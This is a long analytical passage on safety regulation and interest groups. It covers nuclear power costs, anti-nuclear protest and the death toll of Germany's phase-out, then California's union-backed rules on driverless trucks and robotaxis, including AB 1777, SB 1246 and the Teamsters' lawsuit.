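American reactors became more expensive as builders gained practice, though engineers had expected them to get cheaper. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, compared the "overnight" costs of 107 American plants, meaning what each would have cost without interest. The cost per unit of capacity more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Changes of design don't explain this, because all four standard designs they examined became more expensive as utilities built more of them. For three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

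One study divided the cost of a Westinghouse design into 61 items for the years 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the increase. The federal database used in the study includes a list of reasons for the increase, compiled in 1988. According to the list, safety rules multiplied, and designs changed during construction to meet them, so crews had to redo work. Inspections also took up managers' attention, and morale fell. The list does not show how much each reason contributed.

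Eash-Gates and colleagues could estimate this for only one structure, the containment building, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute roughly 30 percent of the increase to safety inspectors and quality checks slowing work on site, roughly 40 percent to other losses of productivity on site, and the remaining 30 percent to research and redesign. The other losses are plausible, since interviews with workers put their unproductive time at 75 percent of scheduled hours, mostly because tools and materials were missing, work areas were crowded, or crews of different trades got in one another's way.

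The 30 percent figure is probably too low an estimate of what safety cost. Westinghouse's newer design relies on natural air flow to cool the reactor in an emergency, which needs a separate steel shell five times as thick as the old one. The thicker shell caused 70 percent of the increase in the containment building's cost after 1987. Eash-Gates and colleagues count the shell as redesign, although safety was one of the reasons for it. But the figure may also be too high for a whole plant. The building's materials and labour made up only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, and inspectors probably slowed work on it more than on the turbine hall.

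Other researchers put more weight on regulation. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, cite a 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, which found that licensing, regulatory delay and backfits contributed significantly to rising costs. Makarin and colleagues also contrast two reactors in Georgia, whose combined price rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, with recent Chinese reactors at about $2 billion each. But Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that independently verified cost figures from China are largely missing. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that might be expected to blame regulators, says it is difficult to separate the effect of rules from that of bad management and design decisions. It adds that some of the rules responded to real events such as the Browns Ferry fire.

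Local opposition may also have raised costs without any new safety rule. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compares plants across countries and links decentralised government to higher nuclear building costs in democracies. Decentralisation gives local opponents more places to object. The paper finds no such link for oil or gas plants, and gas plants usually attract less opposition. But decentralised countries may also have more utilities and regulators, and either could raise costs by itself.

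Opponents were responsible for only part of the cost of safety rules. Productivity fell most steeply between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island. Cohen cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that each month of licensing delay added about a third of one percent to construction costs. Cohen's own estimate was over two-thirds of one percent. At those rates, the eleven extra months associated with objections about accidents would have added roughly 4 to 8 percent, far too little to explain why costs more than doubled. Delay during construction is more expensive because the utility is by then paying interest on most of the plant, and overnight costs exclude this interest.

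### Protest after a cancelled plant

American utilities abandoned 108 of the 237 reactor units they had planned since 1953, according to Piazza and Perretti's *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism* (2019). The paper examines how protesters reacted to cancellations, which might be expected to calm them because the reactors they feared would not be built.

The researchers matched each reactor to every county within 100 miles and counted anti-nuclear protests in those counties from 1960 to 1995, using a Stanford database of events reported in the New York Times. The database has 341 anti-nuclear protests. A county entered the study once a utility had proposed a reactor nearby, which left 2,025 counties. Their model compared each county with itself over time, allowing for income, unemployment, politics, earlier protests and national trends. Each additional cancelled reactor nearby was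 associated with 27 percent more anti-nuclear protest, while each completed one was associated with 14 percent less, and with about 2 percent more protest about other causes.

Montague, Massachusetts, is an example of how a victory for opponents can spread. In 1974 a farmer named Sam Lovejoy sabotaged the weather tower for a nuclear plant planned there, turned himself in and justified the act in a four-page statement. The utility postponed the plant in 1975. The next year Lovejoy and others founded the Clamshell Alliance to fight the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, where police arrested more than 1,400 people in 1977. Protest then spread to two nearby plants, Vermont Yankee and Yankee Rowe, which were already running and had caused little controversy.

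Protest that grew after opponents stopped a plant is some evidence that they wanted to end nuclear power, because people who only wanted one dangerous plant gone had no reason to protest more. But not all opponents wanted that. The Sierra Club, a large conservation group, agreed to support Pacific Gas & Electric's reactors at Diablo Canyon in California in return for a promise to build nothing at Nipomo Dunes, a scenic stretch of coast.

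The 27 percent increase is also small in absolute terms. The study covers 58,734 county-years, and the average county had at most one reported protest every 170 years or so. Cancellations may also have come where the movement was already growing. Piazza and Perretti allowed for earlier protest, found the same pattern when they added controls for each year, and checked the timing of the protests against about 1,400 local newspapers. They did not test whether protest caused the cancellations, and their explanation of nuclear power's decline also includes inflation, rising costs, new regulations and the accidents.

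### What Germany burned instead

The best evidence on what replaces a closed reactor comes from Germany. The country's anti-nuclear movement dates from the 1970s, and opposition to nuclear power was a founding cause of its Green party. After an earthquake and tsunami led to a meltdown at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity that year and planned to close the rest later.

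The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha compared the actual closures with a scenario in which the closed reactors kept running. They used data from 2010 to 2019 to train a machine-learning model that predicts each power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable output and the limits of the grid (Deschenes 2022, *Out of phase*). Coal and net imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The economists put the health cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution.

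Winters, in *The Unintended Consequences*, sets out the details for 2017. Output is in terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) a year.

| | Without the phase-out | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 139.4 | 86.2 | −53.2 |
| Hard coal | 89.8 | 118.3 | +28.5 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 154.3 | 160.4 | +6.1 |
| Gas | 31.6 | 39.8 | +8.2 |
| Oil | 10.7 | 11.1 | +0.4 |
| Net imports | −27.4 | −17.2 | +10.2 |
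| Renewables and others | 175.8 | 175.8 | 0 |
| Deaths a year from burning these fuels | 7,407 | 8,550 | +1,143 |

These are real figures for the total-harm formula. If r is the number of deaths that nuclear power causes per TWh, including the average toll of rare accidents, then

H with the phase-out = 86.2·r + 8,550

H without it = 139.4·r + 7,407

The phase-out therefore added 1,143 − 53.2·r deaths a year, where r is the closed reactors' deaths per TWh. If r is close to zero, that is about 1,140 more deaths, or 15 percent. The phase-out saved lives only if r was above 21.5, which would make the closed reactors nearly as deadly as coal. In the table, lignite causes about 26 deaths per TWh and hard coal about 32. This result doesn't depend on whether the reactors that stayed open were safer than the ones that closed.

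According to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy*, fossil fuels kill many more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima. So r was almost certainly far below 21.5.

The study's main weakness is that it leaves out the intended benefits of the phase-out, a lower risk of accidents and less waste to store, which Deschenes writes are hard to quantify. The deaths are estimates from a pollution model, and nobody can identify the individuals. The table assumes that Germany would have built the same amount of wind and solar power without the phase-out. If the phase-out sped up that building, some of the extra coal would have been burned anyway, although Deschenes says that the shift to coal remains after allowing for this. The table may also undercount deaths, because it includes only those from fuel burned in Germany and so treats imported power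 as harmless even if a neighbour burned coal to supply it.

The death toll may be somewhat high. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* reported the 2019 working paper, which put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year, $8.7 billion of it from 1,100 extra deaths. The published range is lower. Other estimates vary widely, though all those given here are in the thousands. A 2025 preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths in all. WePlanet (2026), a pro-nuclear campaign group, estimates 24,000, assuming that coal replaced nearly all of the lost output until 2023.

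### Using less electricity

In Japan, part of the harm came from people using less electricity. After Fukushima the country gradually shut down all its reactors, and the government ran large campaigns to save electricity. He and Tanaka (2023) compared regions with different saving targets, and also tracked the same regions as their targets changed. Deaths rose significantly where the campaigns asked for larger savings, particularly on very hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. The news site Context gives their estimate as 7,710 early deaths a year from 2011 to 2015, mostly among the elderly.

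The total-harm formula leaves out these deaths. It counts a fall in total use as harmless, which is reasonable for taxi rides but not for cooling in a heatwave. The estimate of deaths also has limits, because the regions with the strictest targets probably had the worst shortages and may have differed in other ways. Opponents are at most partly responsible for these deaths, since an accident, more than a campaign, shut the reactors, and the government could have bought more fuel or told old people to keep the air conditioning on.

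### Opponents who sold the substitute

The decline of nuclear power benefited some of the businesses that sold what replaced it. Makarin and colleagues found that the fossil-fuel industry increased its contributions to members of the US Congress after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union. They also compared each member's votes over time and found that, after Chernobyl but not before, members cast more votes against nuclear power when they received more fossil-fuel money.

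In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy after Chernobyl. Makarin and colleagues checked whether these members simply cared more about safety, and found that they were no more likely than others to speak about other safety or health issues, which is close to a direct test of motive. In Yandle's terms, the miners were the bootleggers, who support a restriction because they gain from it. But these members may also have known and cared about pit villages, and the union's interest was plain to everyone.

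Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown in reactor building after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution, 141 million of them in the United States. They warn against taking the figure literally, and the paper is preliminary. They also found that when democracies stopped building reactors, old ones ran past their planned retirement dates, an effect the formula leaves out. Incident reports show that such plants are more likely to have accidents. So blocking new reactors can increase both coal burning and the risk per unit of the remaining nuclear power.

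### What opponents can answer

Their most serious reply, which is true, is that a count of past deaths can't measure the risk of a very rare, very large accident. But on the German numbers, for the closures to have prevented as many deaths as they caused, the reactors would have needed to have an accident that killed 100,000 people about once every 90 years if they had stayed open, or one that killed 10,000 about once every nine years.

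Nuclear accidents also cause harm besides deaths. Makarin and colleagues put the cost of the emergency response and clean-up at Chernobyl at about $68 billion, and write that the Ukrainian government still spends 5 to 7 percent of its budget on the consequences. If a euro is worth roughly a dollar, Germany's health cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year adds up to $68 billion every 8 to 23 years. Even with the clean-up cost counted, accidents would have to be very frequent to justify that health cost.

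None of these studies includes the cost of nuclear waste, so waste is a fair objection. But closing a reactor early avoids only the waste it would have produced in its remaining years. The waste argument is stronger against plants that have not been built.

The economic reply has better support. Many American plants would probably have failed even without opponents. Cohen explains that a nuclear plant took ten to twelve years to plan and build, so utilities had to forecast demand that far ahead, and their forecasts proved wrong after the 1973 oil embargo. She also cites a Congressional Budget Office finding that financing was the major cause of 20 percent of construction delays. With costs rising and inflation making loans expensive, cancelling was often sensible. A utility that cancelled because demand had stalled might not have needed a coal plant either, in which case the cancellation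 caused no extra air pollution. If this is right, opponents deserve less blame for the coal deaths and less credit for preventing any accidents the cancelled reactors would have had.

The French case suggests that opponents mattered where the system gave them ways to intervene. Piazza and Perretti describe the French movement as large and unambiguously defeated. France had centralised licensing and state finance, and by 2017 nuclear power supplied 72 percent of its electricity. But state finance also protected French reactors from private lenders' doubts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of protest.

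### When a delay is worth it

A delay that ends in a better rule is different from a closure. Suppose opponents hold up a reactor for D years while coal and gas do its work, and the rule they win then lowers its risk by d deaths per TWh for the L years that it runs. The delay saves lives if

L·d > D·(r_old − r_new)

If the difference on the right is the German figure of 21.5 deaths per TWh, the delay is one year and the reactor runs for 40 years, the rule must remove at least 21.5/40, or about 0.54, deaths per TWh. A large reactor makes 7 or 8 TWh a year, so this is about four deaths a year. An accident that kills 10,000 people and has a 1 in 2,500 chance of happening each year would cause the same number of deaths on average. That risk seems high for an average reactor, since there have been three meltdown accidents in the world and Makarin and colleagues count 441 reactors in operation,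 but it isn't absurd for an early reactor whose emergency cooling might not have worked.

For a five-year delay to prevent as many deaths as it causes, the rule must completely remove a risk five times as large as for a one-year delay. For cancelling the reactor to do so, that one plant would otherwise need to have an accident of that size about once every 60 years. American coal plants in the 1970s were probably dirtier than German ones in 2017, so waiting probably caused more deaths then. Our World in Data's figures for coal deaths come from European plants with good pollution controls, and it describes them as conservative. Delay causes almost no extra deaths if wind, solar or lower demand fills the gap, as it might today.

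By this test, taking part in the emergency-cooling hearings was one of the more defensible things nuclear opponents did. Existing reactors kept running under the interim limits while the argument went on, so the stricter rule reduced their output only slightly. But new plants waited longer for permits when intervenors raised the issue of accidents.

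## Requiring a human operator in driverless trucks

The Teamsters, the American union that represents truck and delivery drivers, want a trained person on board every driverless truck. This is a simpler demand than those of nuclear power's opponents, who argued about pipes, coolant and radiation doses. In a press release, the Teamsters (2026) cite a poll in which four in five California voters supported requiring a human operator in all self-driving trucks and delivery vehicles. The union calls the trucks an existential threat to its members' livelihoods. It also warns that they weigh up to 16 times as much as a driverless taxi and travel at highway speed. The union is open about defending jobs, so we still need to check whether the rule would also protect people on the road.

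Until April 2026, California was the only state that banned large self-driving vehicles, partly because unions had long objected that the vehicles would displace workers (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*).

### What a person in the cab costs

Trucking companies want driverless trucks largely because drivers are expensive. In an invented example, an ordinary truck costs $2.30 a mile to run, including $1 for the driver, and self-driving equipment and remote support staff cost 30 cents a mile. A truck with nobody on board then costs $1.60 a mile, a saving of 70 cents. If a mandate requires a human operator on board, the truck costs $2.60 a mile, 30 cents more than an ordinary truck.

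Requiring an operator also limits a truck's hours, unless regulators decide that sitting in the cab doesn't count as driving. Federal rules allow a truck driver 11 hours of driving before a ten-hour break, so a truck with one driver stands idle for much of the day. A truck with no one on board could run almost around the clock and spread its purchase price over more miles. With an operator, companies would still keep any savings from the software on fuel, crashes and insurance, but for most that probably isn't enough reason to buy it.

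In the total-harm formula, the mandate mainly lowers q, the new technology's share of use. If hardly anyone buys driverless trucks, total harm stays at Q·r_old, the present toll of ordinary trucking. The mandate therefore reduces harm only if driverless trucks are more dangerous than trucks with drivers. The union may be right that they are, but the mandate would keep them off the road just as effectively if they were ten times safer.

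A temporary mandate differs from a permanent one because the operator is there to catch mistakes during testing, and the company accepts the cost in return for information.

### Two bills and two vetoes

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has allowed small vehicles with nobody on board since 2018. In early 2023 it was gathering information for rules that would extend this to heavy trucks. Before it finished, the unions went to the state Legislature, where, according to Fortune (2023), their campaign contributions gave them considerably more influence.

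Assembly Bill 316, by the Democrat Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, would have required a trained driver in any self-driving vehicle over 10,001 pounds. More than 100 Teamsters joined her when she announced it. Both houses passed it by large majorities, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2023. He said the existing rules were sufficient and "this bill is not needed at this time" (Carrier Management, 2023).

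In a narrow sense he was right, because the existing rules did not allow heavy trucks to drive themselves at all, so the bill would not have made any road safer that year. It was meant to bind the DMV before the agency wrote new rules. Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, the head of the California Labor Federation, called the veto shocking and driverless trucks dangerous, and estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state, according to Insurance Journal's *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Have Human Drivers Ride in Autonomous Trucks* (2023).

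The bill covered everything from UPS delivery vans to the largest trucks. The Teamsters' safety argument is about 80,000-pound vehicles at highway speed, but a van just over the bill's weight threshold weighs an eighth of that, and lighter driverless vehicles were already legal on the same city streets. There may still be a safety reason to set the threshold there, since a loaded van takes longer to stop than a car, but the threshold also covers delivery work that many Teamsters do.

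Aguiar-Curry introduced much the same bill again in 2024 as AB 2286. Besides the mandate, both bills contained two reporting duties that would have produced evidence. Under the 2024 version, manufacturers would have had to report any collision that caused damage, injury or death within ten days. By 2030 or five years after testing began, whichever was later, the DMV would have had to report to lawmakers on how the technology performed, according to the California Air Resources Board's 2024 summary of the bill. That report would have given the Legislature an occasion to reconsider the mandate, although not before 2030. Newsom vetoed the bill on 27 September 2024, in a message that referred to his earlier veto, according to Safety+Health's *California governor again vetoes bill banning large driverless trucks*.

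Her next bill, AB 33 of 2025, would bar driverless vehicles, apparently of any size, from delivering goods to homes or businesses. Carrying a parcel instead of a passenger seems unlikely to make a driverless car more dangerous. In July 2026 the bill was on the state Senate's inactive file.

### The rules of April 2026

The DMV had been drafting its own rules since 2021, according to FreightWaves' *Teamsters suit tests California's driverless truck rules*. It adopted them on 28 April 2026. Heavy trucks can now get permits, though heavy passenger vehicles generally still can't, as the law firm Covington (2026) notes.

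California requires a human operator in driverless trucks only until the company has qualified to do without one. According to a trade association's summary, NEFI's *Teamsters Sue To Clock California Autonomous Vehicles Rules For Heavy Duty Trucks* (2026), a company must complete 500,000 test miles with a safety driver behind the wheel, then another 500,000 with nobody on board. Ten trucks that each covered 100,000 miles a year would finish a stage in six months. The company then submits a safety case, a structured argument that its trucks are safe, before it applies to operate commercially.

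The DMV also gained smaller penalties. Until April it could only suspend or revoke the permit of a company that broke the rules, as it did with Cruise, a robotaxi company that lost its permits to run cars without a driver. That penalty is hard to use for anything less than a serious failure. The DMV can now cut the number of vehicles, restrict the roads, weather or hours in which they run, or order the company to put a test driver or support worker on board. This last power lets the DMV require a human operator at one company because of its record.

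The reporting rules are also broader. According to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), companies must send the DMV crash reports under every type of permit, in the federal format, and must keep doing so even if the federal government drops its own requirement. They must also report total miles, system failures and every time a vehicle becomes immobilised, and companies with testing permits must report braking events. Without the total miles, nobody can calculate the risk of a crash from the number of crashes.

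Some of the DMV's reporting requirements resemble those in bills Newsom had vetoed. AB 316 and AB 2286 would have required truck makers to report collisions, and AB 3061, which he vetoed in 2024, would have required reports of collisions, traffic violations and disengagements (moments when the automated system stops driving). The bills may have influenced the DMV, or it may have planned the reporting anyway, since it began drafting its rules before any of them.

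### The Teamsters' lawsuit

Teamsters California, which represents more than 250,000 people, sued the DMV in Alameda County on 5 August 2026 to have the rules thrown out. Its main claim is that the DMV skipped a required economic study. California agencies must prepare this study, called a standardised regulatory impact assessment, for any rule with more than $50 million in costs or benefits in its first year. The DMV put the cost at $5.8 million and did not prepare one. The union puts the direct cost at almost $288 million and the total at almost $576 million, as Riquelmy reports in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*.

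The union's direct estimate could be more than five times too high and still exceed the threshold. The DMV also said that the rules were unlikely to eliminate any jobs in California. This is defensible for the first year, when companies will mostly be testing trucks with drivers on board, but not as a longer-term forecast, since companies develop the trucks partly to need fewer drivers.

The union's large figure is an odd one to use against the rules, though, because much of it is money that truck companies would spend in California on buildings, vehicles, test drivers and service technicians. The union argues that the rules would bring so much investment that the state should have studied them first. Yet in its press release it warns about jobs, and in the complaint it says that driverless trucks could eventually eliminate more than 200,000 of them.

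The suit also accuses the DMV of failing to consider the risk to other drivers. But the union wants an economic study, and a judge who ordered it would not be deciding whether the trucks were safe. The Calvert Cliffs ruling had the same limit, but the review in that case covered the environment, which was what the plaintiffs cared about. The review the union wants would cover costs and jobs. It might delay the trucks, and more freight would travel with human drivers during the delay, but the DMV would learn little about crashes.

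The suit has not stopped the DMV from issuing permits. Days after the union filed it, the DMV gave the first two to Aurora Innovation and Kodiak AI, and Kodiak began running a handful of trucks around its office in Mountain View. According to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026), the trucks must carry a safety driver and may not test on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less unless they are on a direct route. At the start of September the case was still pending and other applications were moving ahead. The union may have better prospects in politics than in court. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and Xavier Becerra, a candidate to succeed him, promised during the campaign to reverse the truck rules.

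### Driverless cars that block the road

The other line of California rules began with complaints from San Francisco officials, who objected less to crashes than to driverless cars that stopped and would not move. In January 2023 the city's transport authority asked state regulators to refuse Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, permission to run a commercial service throughout the city. Its letter described 911 calls about cars that blocked traffic for minutes to hours, often on streets with buses and bicycles. The authority thought the real number of stops was much higher, because most of the reported ones happened late at night, when few people were there to see them.

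AB 1777, by the San Francisco assemblymember Phil Ting, followed in 2024, and Newsom signed it. The Assembly's transport committee names the immobilised cars as the driving force behind the law, and Police1, a news site for police officers, also describes it as a response to incidents in the city. From 1 July 2026 it required companies that run vehicles with nobody on board to:

- answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds, with a person who knows where the vehicles are and can stop them or have them moved;
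- fit each vehicle with a two-way voice link, so that a firefighter standing beside it can reach that person just as fast;
- direct the fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes when emergency officials send a message.

Police officers can also issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a car with no driver breaks a traffic law.

None of this requires a person in the vehicle. The law specifies what has to happen when something goes wrong and leaves the company to work out how. The law adds some cost, but across a fleet that cost is small compared with paying a driver in every vehicle. In the formula, the law lowers r_new and barely changes q.

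The blackout of 20 December 2025 happened after Newsom had signed AB 1777 but before its duties took effect. A substation fire cut power across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), a union of service and public workers, correctly rounds this to over 1,500 stoppages. Senator Dave Cortese's office changed it to 1,500 stalled vehicles, and a Senate committee to thousands, but the original figure is a count of stops, and one car could have stopped several times. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted the company's chief executive himself.

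### From one in three to no ratio at all

SEIU California sponsored the bill that followed, Cortese's Senate Bill 1246. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants, who advise a car from a distance, but do not steer it, when it meets a situation it can't handle. The bill's most ambitious clause set a minimum number of them. The version of 24 March 2026 required at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three robotaxis (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1246 (Cortese)*, 2026). By 18 May the minimum had fallen to one for every five.

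The clause would have created a lot of work. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. With the whole fleet out at once, a one-to-three ratio would need 1,000 assistants and one-to-five would need 600. Staffing 600 posts around the clock would take about 2,500 full-time workers (600 × 168 hours ÷ 40), compared with about 300 for the 70 posts. The figures for the two ratios are upper limits, because some of the cars run in other states and nobody outside the company knew how many were operating at a given moment.

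The evidence for the new number came from Bogg and Birrell's study *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, which the Assembly's transport committee summarised. They examined how many automated vehicles one person can supervise, and treated watching separately from remote driving. Supervisors were most aware of the situation and made the best decisions with five vehicles. They could cope with brief surges of up to nine before they began to miss things. With only three, they tended to micromanage, mistaking normal driving for a fault and taking control when they didn't need to.

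Bogg and Birrell's supervisors were underloaded at the ratio in the union's original bill. The amended ratio was the one that gave their best result, but it was a minimum, so a company could still have assigned one person to three cars.

The study also measured a different job from the one Waymo's assistants do. Bogg and Birrell's supervisors watched their vehicles continuously, while a remote assistant mostly waits for a car to ask for help, so the number of assistants needed depends on how many cars ask at once. Seventy may be plenty on an ordinary night, but they plainly weren't enough in the blackout. If, as a worst case, all 1,593 stops had come at once and each had needed two minutes of an assistant's time, 70 assistants would have taken about 45 minutes to clear them, and 600 about five. The stops were actually spread out, but the union's concern about capacity was reasonable.

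The committee recommended striking the ratio anyway. It argued that Bogg and Birrell's work suggested higher ratios were still safe, which is true for up to about nine vehicles but hardly for 43. Its better argument was that a ratio fixed in law would not change as the cars improved. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected more broadly to rigid rules that specify methods instead of performance in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026). The industry's association wanted lawmakers to see how the 30-second rule worked first.

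The bill no longer contained the ratio when the next committee heard it on 1 July. The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) notes that the text still defined "autonomous passenger service vehicle", although no clause now used the term. The Assembly passed the final version by 65 votes to 11, the Senate agreed by 28 to 7, and Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2028. The full text is in *SB 1246* (2026) on GovBuddy, a legislative tracking site.

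| | March 2026 | May 2026 | As signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote staff for robotaxis | At least 1 per 3 cars | At least 1 per 5 cars | No ratio; enough staff to respond immediately to all calls |
| Technician at the scene | Within 10 minutes | Within a maximum time that the DMV sets | Immediate dispatch; DMV guidelines on reasonable times |
| Who must be in the US with a licence valid in California | Remote assistants, remote drivers, technicians | The same | Remote drivers only |
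| Moving a stuck vehicle | Emergency steering wheel in every vehicle | A means to disable the vehicle and put it in neutral | If there are no manual controls, remote staff must be able to release, move or shut down the vehicle |
| Fine for an ordinary obstruction | $1,000 after 5 minutes | $1,000 after 5 minutes | None for the obstruction itself |
| Fine for obstructing an emergency | $10,000 | $10,000 | Up to $10,000, if it lasts over 30 minutes after officials request a technician |

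The signed law replaced the ratio of one assistant per five cars with a performance standard. A manufacturer must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions identified in its own hazard analysis, and enough staff to respond immediately. For the blackout this is arguably a better rule, because it is based on peak demand, but it relies on the company's own estimate of that peak. The duty to respond also lapses when a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the cars, which could easily happen in a large power cut.

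The dropped clauses were mostly those with the most jobs at stake. The original licence rule would have excluded the workers Waymo uses in other states and the Philippines. The bill's author and sponsor defended it on safety grounds, arguing that remote staff should know California traffic law and that long distances delay signals. But the transport committee also recorded SEIU's other argument, that the new jobs driverless cars create should be in the United States because the cars replace American workers. Waymo has told Congress that its remote staff don't steer the cars, so they probably count as assistants, whom the signed rule doesn't cover.

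A similar rule about technicians survived in a weaker form. Technicians had to work for the manufacturer or for a contractor with at least 50 technicians. The communications committee called this standard "seemingly arbitrary" as a safety measure and pointed out that a small local tow company might arrive sooner. The final law also lets a contractor use tow operators that already have arrangements with public agencies such as the police.

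The steering-wheel clause would have hurt Zoox far more than Waymo, because Zoox builds cars in California without a steering wheel, while Waymo's cars already had a manual override. In Salop and Scheffman's account, a mandatory standard is the cheapest way for a firm that already meets it to burden a rival. But the industry's association opposed the bill, so the uneven effect was probably an accident of drafting.

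### What the crash figures can show

The transport committee's analysis of June 2026 also gives crash figures. Companies reported 927 crashes of automated vehicles to the federal road safety agency in the preceding 12 months. Since it began collecting reports in 2021, the agency had received 218 that involved injury, 183 of them minor and seven serious, and reports of two deaths. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, 4.2 million of them with nobody on board. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

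The crash and mileage figures can't be combined into a reliable death rate. The crashes come from the whole country but the test miles only from California, the periods differ, and companies must report crashes that other drivers caused. Two deaths over at least 61.5 million miles is at most about 3.3 per 100 million, compared with a little over one for all American driving. The true rate for driverless vehicles is lower than 3.3 because the mileage count is incomplete, but these figures are not enough to tell whether it is above or below the human average.

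There is much less evidence for heavy trucks. California's self-driving miles include none driven by heavy trucks, which could not legally drive themselves there until April 2026. Aurora has completed a 1,000-mile driverless operation in another state, but that is almost no evidence about deaths. If a truck has fatal crashes at rate r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3, so n miles without a fatal crash rule out only rates above about 3/n. A company that completed both of California's test stages, a total of a million miles, without a fatal crash could rule out only a rate above 300 per 100 million miles. Trucks with drivers have roughly two per 100 million miles. To show that its trucks were at least as safe, the company would need about 150 million miles without a fatal crash.

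This helps the Teamsters, because the DMV will have to admit the trucks before anybody can know their death rate. But a person in the cab would help only if they noticed a fault in time, and people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver on board. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone.

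The committee's crash totals do not separate vehicles with a person on board from those without. The new DMV reports might allow a comparison, since they cover miles and crashes under every type of permit. But companies remove the driver first where their software works best, so the driverless miles would look safer for reasons unrelated to the driver. A fair comparison would need the same software on the same roads. According to the committee, 58 percent of the crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. If most of these were other drivers hitting a self-driving car from behind, a person on board could have done little to prevent them.

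A person on board is most obviously useful after the vehicle has stopped. In the blackout, someone in each car could have driven it out of the junction. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, reports that when a driverless car got stuck near a grass fire outside Redwood City in August 2025, a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it.

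The industry's objection to the ten-minute technician rule strengthens this case for trucks. Opponents of the rule told the Senate that a vehicle on a highway might be more than an hour away from help, and that one stretch of Interstate 40 has over 60 miles between exits. If so, an 80,000-pound truck that stops there could be a hazard for a long time, and a person in the cab could at least move it or warn traffic. This is probably the best safety argument for the mandate, and it is odd that the Teamsters don't make it in their press release. Remote drivers or recovery crews along the route would be cheaper, but somebody would have to require them.

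### Where each rule came from

The clearest result of union pressure is California's ban on heavy self-driving vehicles, which lasted about a decade. Unions were only part of the reason for the ban, and it ended despite their opposition. Companies developed their trucks in other states in the meantime, so Californians kept the risks of ordinary trucking, and nobody can yet say whether the new trucks would have helped or harmed them. Unions also won AB 96 in 2023, a labour law that sets no safety standard but requires public transit employers to notify the union and bargain before they introduce driverless vehicles.

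AB 1777 came mainly from San Francisco. The city's agencies documented the stops, a San Francisco lawmaker wrote the bill, and the Legislature's committee traces it to those incidents. This is a fire alarm in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense. It is credible by Bawn's test because robotaxis don't threaten the jobs of police officers and firefighters. Their organisations also backed SB 1246, though some of them are unions, so labour and first responders overlap. The League of California Cities supported SB 1246 too, because companies had no duty to send anyone when their cars blocked a road and local crews had to deal with it (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*).

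The blackout's effect was on SB 1246, whose sponsor began its case for the bill with the blackout. It can't explain AB 1777, which Newsom had signed more than a year earlier, or much of the DMV's rules, since the DMV had already announced its changes in April 2025. The committee attributes major changes in those rules to immobilised cars in general.

Even there, SEIU shares the credit with legislative staff. One of the clauses that best fits the blackout requires a company whose whole fleet fails to tell local authorities at once where its cars are, and to send technicians to those it can't recover remotely. The clause isn't in the committees' summaries of the March and May versions. The transport committee proposed it in its list of amendments, and the signed law follows the committee's wording closely. The same is true of the DMV guidelines on response times and the remote release for cars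 without steering wheels. Judging by whose wording survived, much of the law's safety content came from legislative staff who were cutting down the union's bill. But they had a bill to amend only because SEIU had sponsored one, and the industry wanted no bill at all that year.

Heavy trucks gained the least from AB 1777 and SB 1246. AB 1777's emergency line and two-minute rule apply to them, but its voice link and override duties don't, and the law lets the DMV decide whether to write substitutes. SB 1246 kept that exemption and added a duty to send technicians. The Teamsters supported SB 1246, but the rule they most wanted for trucks would have kept the driver.

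## Crew numbers and inspections: unions in rail, aviation and mining

Trains, airliners and coal mines have much longer records than driverless trucks. In the name of safety, unions of train crews and pilots have demanded a minimum number of people on board, as the Teamsters do for trucks, while miners' unions have put much of their effort into making employers obey existing rules.

### Two people on a train

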